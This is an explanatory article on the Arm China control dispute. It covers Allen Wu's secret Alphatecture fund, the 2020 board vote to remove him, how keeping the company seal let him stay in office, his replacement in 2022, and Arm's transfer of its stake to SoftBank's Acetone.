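As sole owner, Arm could appoint and dismiss every director of Arm China. After the sale, it needed the support of directors it had not chosen. According to Arm's annual report for the year to March 2025, Acetone, the SoftBank company that holds Arm's former stake, appoints a minority of the directors, and certain measures need the consent of a supermajority or of the whole board. Arm does not list these measures or give the size of the supermajority.

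SoftBank's directors can therefore stop some decisions but cannot push any through alone.

| Votes needed on the board | Can SoftBank's directors pass it alone? | Can they block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | No | No |
| A supermajority | No | Perhaps, depending on the threshold |
| Every director | No | Yes |

Chinese company law also requires two thirds of shareholders' votes for the biggest changes, such as a merger or new articles of association. Acetone's 48% is enough to block these changes, and Hopu's 35% is just enough.

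Arm and Hopu treated a seven-to-one vote to dismiss Wu as valid, so dismissing a chief executive apparently does not require unanimity. According to TechNode, Arm had appointed four of the directors at the time. Eight directors voted, so Arm had appointed half the board unless at least one other director did not vote.

Critics in 2018 noticed that Arm was giving up its majority, but no one is known to have warned publicly that year that the owners might be unable to remove a chief executive. That criticism came after 2020, and some of it was fierce. SemiAnalysis' *The Semiconductor Heist of the Century* called Arm China's claim to an independent path "the tech heist of the century". The phrase overstates what happened, because Arm still owned its designs and Arm China kept paying for them, though sometimes late.

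### Allen Wu and the Alphatecture fund

Wu joined Arm in 2004, took charge of its Chinese business in 2009 and entered its global executive committee in 2014, according to Caixin Global's *Self-Dealing Dispute Lies at Heart of Arm Ltd.'s Dustup with China CEO* (2020). He pushed for an independent company in China and became its chairman and chief executive.

People familiar with the matter told Caixin that Wu's relations with Arm's board were strained before the sale, because he often made operating decisions without its consent. Others thought the Chinese market required that style. These accounts date from June 2020, when the dispute was already public, so hindsight may have influenced them. If they are right, Arm gave up its majority when it already had doubts about the man who would run the company.

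The two sides also disagreed over who owned Zhouyi, the AI technology that Arm China launched in November 2018. A source told Caixin that Arm China's engineers had heavily modified an existing Arm product to create it. Wu then promoted Zhouyi as Arm China's own design.

The complaint that led to Wu's dismissal came in late 2019, when whistleblowers told Arm that he had secretly set up Alphatecture, a fund that invested in Chinese startups. The fund was based in the Cayman Islands and had raised at least $10 million, according to a Telegraph report summarised in TechRadar's *Arm sacks China boss over secret Cayman Islands activity*. Wu's accusers also alleged that he had told clients and investors that SoftBank and Arm China's board approved of the fund.

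Alphatecture's investment in Bestechnic, which designs chips for headsets and smart speakers, shows the conflict of interest. Bestechnic bought 25 million yuan ($3.5 million) of IP from Arm China in 2019. If Wu gave such a customer a discount, Arm China and Arm would lose income, but the fund's stake in the customer would gain value. SemiAnalysis repeated an allegation that Wu had offered customers discounts in return for investing in Alphatecture, which would be considerably worse than failing to disclose the fund. Arm China, still under Wu, called the allegations groundless.

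### The vote of June 2020

Arm's investigation took about six months. Arm told Wu on 1 June 2020 that it was suspending him, and on 4 June Arm China's board voted seven to one to remove him. Arm announced the decision on 10 June and named Ken Phua and Phil Tang as interim co-chief executives.

Within hours, Arm China posted on its WeChat account that Wu was still in charge. It argued that the board meeting had been improperly convened and that Wu remained its legal representative, according to Yicai Global's *Board Decision to Replace CEO Is Illegal, Arm China Says*. It also claimed to have dismissed Tang in May for unspecified "major violations".

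In a joint response reproduced in CnTechPost's *What happened to ARM China?* (2020), Arm and Hopu said that whistleblowers and several current and former employees had complained about Wu, and that he had failed to disclose conflicts of interest. They considered his removal to be in Arm China's best interests. On 15 June, Wu published a petition supporting him, signed by 12 of Arm China's roughly 600 employees.

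### Why the seal kept Wu in office

A Chinese company acts through its legal representative, an individual registered with the authorities, and through its official seal, or chop. A document stamped with the seal normally binds the company. The company also normally needs the seal to apply to change its registered details, including its legal representative.

The board could vote to dismiss Wu, but it needed a stamp to register the decision, and he would not provide it. A source close to Arm told Caixin that the directors had known about this risk when they voted and that it was "the reality in China".

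The seal also allowed Wu to act in Arm China's name. In 2021 the company sued three employees who had returned to their jobs after it fired them. Bloomberg's *UK chip giant Arm's battle over ousting China CEO escalates* describes the suit as one of a group of lawsuits aimed at keeping Wu in power. TechNode reported an allegation that he was paying his legal costs from Arm China's bank account, which would mean the owners were partly funding the case against themselves.

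SoftBank and Hopu asked the Shenzhen authorities for a replacement seal in 2020 but did not get one until 2022. Some observers suspected that senior officials were protecting Wu, though TechNode said nobody could verify this. eeNews Analog's *ARM's China struggle threatens $40bn Nvidia deal* cited reports that he had support in parts of the Shenzhen government. Wu's side was also challenging the vote in court, and officials may not have wanted to choose a winner before the judges ruled.

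### Wu's shareholdings and his legal case

Wu also controlled four of Arm China's six shareholders, according to a Financial Times report republished by PE Insights, and two of those companies sued in Shenzhen over his dismissal. His stake was 16.7%, according to Chinese corporate records reported in South China Morning Post's *Arm China CEO asserts semiconductor venture's right to pursue IPO*.

In the 2022 shareholder list, the four companies and partnerships other than Arm and Hopu's vehicle held a total of 16.67%, so Wu's "stake" was almost certainly their combined holdings. Most of it was the 13.3% held by Anchuang Growth, a partnership that held other investors' money. Wu could therefore claim about a sixth of the votes, but he probably owned much less than a sixth of the company's value.

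In a 2022 interview with the South China Morning Post, Wu gave a second reason for calling the vote invalid. He said that he and Hopu were "persons acting in concert", meaning shareholders who have agreed to vote together, and that Hopu's side therefore should not have voted against him. The newspaper could not reach Hopu for comment. Arm replied that the board's decision was final and complied with Chinese law.

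The claim could have mattered to the result. If all four of Arm's directors voted to remove Wu, three others did too, and switching those three votes would have produced a four-four tie. But an agreement between shareholders does not obviously bind directors, who are supposed to act for the company, and breaking one would more likely give Wu grounds to sue Hopu than invalidate the vote.

Wu described the wider dispute as a clash over Arm China's independence. He said Arm feared political risk and wanted him to turn away his biggest client, which he did not name. "Those are my risks, not theirs," he told the newspaper. He also said the Chinese shareholders, who held 51%, could list Arm China in Shanghai or Hong Kong without Arm's approval. Even if that was legally correct, he could not speak for the 51%, because Hopu controlled most of it and wanted him removed.

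### Was the Chinese majority to blame?

The main conflict at Arm China was between the owners and their manager, Wu. Hopu, the largest Chinese shareholder, signed the statement against Wu and kept to that position for two years. At least three of the seven votes to remove him must have come from directors whom Arm had not appointed. A source close to Arm China told Yicai in June 2020 that Arm was fighting Chinese investors for control, but Hopu's position and the board vote suggest otherwise.

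Observers told Caixin that the Hopu group had little choice. Arm China was still largely a sales unit for Arm's products, with three technologies of its own compared with more than 1,000 at Arm. Wu disagreed and indicated in 2022 that Arm China could carry on without Arm, but if he was wrong, Hopu's investment would have been worth far less.

The sale made Wu harder to remove. It gave him shareholders through which he could sue, gave Arm a partner whose votes he could claim, and made his description of Arm China as an independent Chinese company more plausible. Arm might have had trouble with the seal even if it had kept the whole company, since a manager can also refuse to hand over the seal of a foreign-owned subsidiary.

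### How the owners replaced Wu

The dispute ended when Shenzhen accepted the owners' choice of successor. At the end of April 2022, the board voted unanimously to appoint Liu Renchen and Eric Chen as co-chief executives, and the city registered Liu as legal representative and general manager. An Arm spokesperson said in Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced* that the city also issued Liu a new seal and business licence. Even if Wu kept the old seal, it no longer gave him authority over the company.

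Liu came from a Tsinghua University research institute in Shenzhen, while Chen was a managing partner at SoftBank's Vision Fund. The pairing looks like a compromise between the Shenzhen government and SoftBank, although neither has described it that way. SoftBank had to win over the Shenzhen government before it could remove Wu, according to Caixin Global's *How SoftBank Wrestled Back Control of Arm China* (2022). Pan's *SoftBank wins key corporate battle in China by ousting defiant CEO* also mentions the Chinese government's "apparent help".

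Li (2022) reported in *Battle for Control of Arm's China JV Rages On* that Wu denied ever having been fired and said the new appointments were invalid because the board had not ratified them.

In May 2022, a little-known firm called Lotcap said it had signed a letter of intent to buy 51% of Arm China from Amber Leading, Anchuang Growth and Arm Ecosystem Holdings, according to Caixin Global's *Mysterious Firm Seeks Controlling Stake in Arm China* (2022). Those three shareholders together owned 51%. But Hopu held its stake through Amber Leading, and Arm's later filings still show Hopu with about 35%, so the purchase evidently did not go through.

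### What the dispute cost Arm

Arm admits that Arm China has paid it late and that it had to spend resources to collect the money. It also had trouble getting accurate information from Arm China on time. Arm says these problems did not materially affect its operations and that it believes it has resolved the causes of the information problem.

Arm's income from China rose by about 11% in the year to March 2022, in the middle of the dispute, which supports the claim that the damage was limited. Wu said that Arm China had revenue of $700 million in 2021 and that about $500 million of it was Arm's share. Both he and Arm relied on the company's sales during the dispute.

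The dispute did more harm to SoftBank's plans to sell Arm. In September 2020 SoftBank agreed to sell it to the American chip company Nvidia for $40 billion. The Financial Times called removing Wu a major obstacle to the deal, and a person close to Arm China's board told the newspaper that it had only even odds of success. The sale collapsed in February 2022, mainly because competition regulators opposed it, so Wu was at most a minor cause.

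SoftBank then planned to list Arm on the stock market instead, which made Arm China's accounts a more pressing problem because Arm owned nearly half of the company. Arm had disclosed in an annual report that Arm China's auditors had not accepted the audit of its accounts because of the dispute. Wu blamed Arm, which he said had refused to approve the accounts.

### The transfer to Acetone

On 28 March 2022, a month before Shenzhen registered Wu's successor, Arm transferred its entire stake in Arm China to Acetone. The Wire China reported that the aim was to make it easier for Arm to list in America by simplifying its accounts. That explanation fits the audit problem, because a direct owner of nearly half of Arm China would normally have to report its share of the company's profits, which requires reliable figures.

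Arm owns 10% of Acetone, which holds 48% of Arm China, so Arm's indirect economic interest in Arm China is about 4.8%. Arm's accounts for the year to March 2026 carry the Acetone investment at fair value, which Arm re-estimates every quarter, according to its *Description of Business and Summary of Significant Accounting Policies*.

Arm's voting power is lower still, because its shares in Acetone carry no votes. It also has no right of its own to a seat on Arm China's board. The author James Ashton told The Wire China that it "cannot be optimal" for Arm to have no more say than a 4.8% holding would give it, though formally Arm has even less.

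The transfer changed less in practice than it might seem from these numbers, because SoftBank controls both Arm and Acetone, and the Chinese shareholders gained no votes. The transfer matters more to Arm's outside investors. Arm earns a large share of its revenue through Arm China, but only SoftBank can vote the stake that protects that revenue.

### Who runs Arm China now?

Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, was still a director of Arm China in 2025, as SoftBank's appointee. In April 2026 he also became chief executive of SoftBank Group International, which manages some of SoftBank's other companies. Arm describes that job as limited and part-time but warns that it could create conflicts of interest. The second role also makes it even harder to separate Arm's influence over Arm China from SoftBank's.

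Wu and companies he controlled had brought several lawsuits since April 2022 over Arm China's governance and its board's actions, and the litigation continued in 2025. Arm China had won every case decided at trial by the time of Arm's 2025 annual report, although some could still be appealed. Arm warned that if Arm China lost, its management could change and SoftBank's oversight of it could weaken.

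Co-chief executives Liu and Chen, one of whom had come from SoftBank, stepped down in February 2025. Chen Feng, a former deputy general manager of the Chinese chip company Rockchip, replaced them as sole chief executive, according to Caixin Global's *Arm's China Venture Hires New CEO* (2025). He was still chief executive on 19 November 2026, when he spoke at a chip design conference in Beijing, according to 快科技's *GPU不再一家独大！安谋科技CEO陈锋：CPU杀回来啦* (2026).
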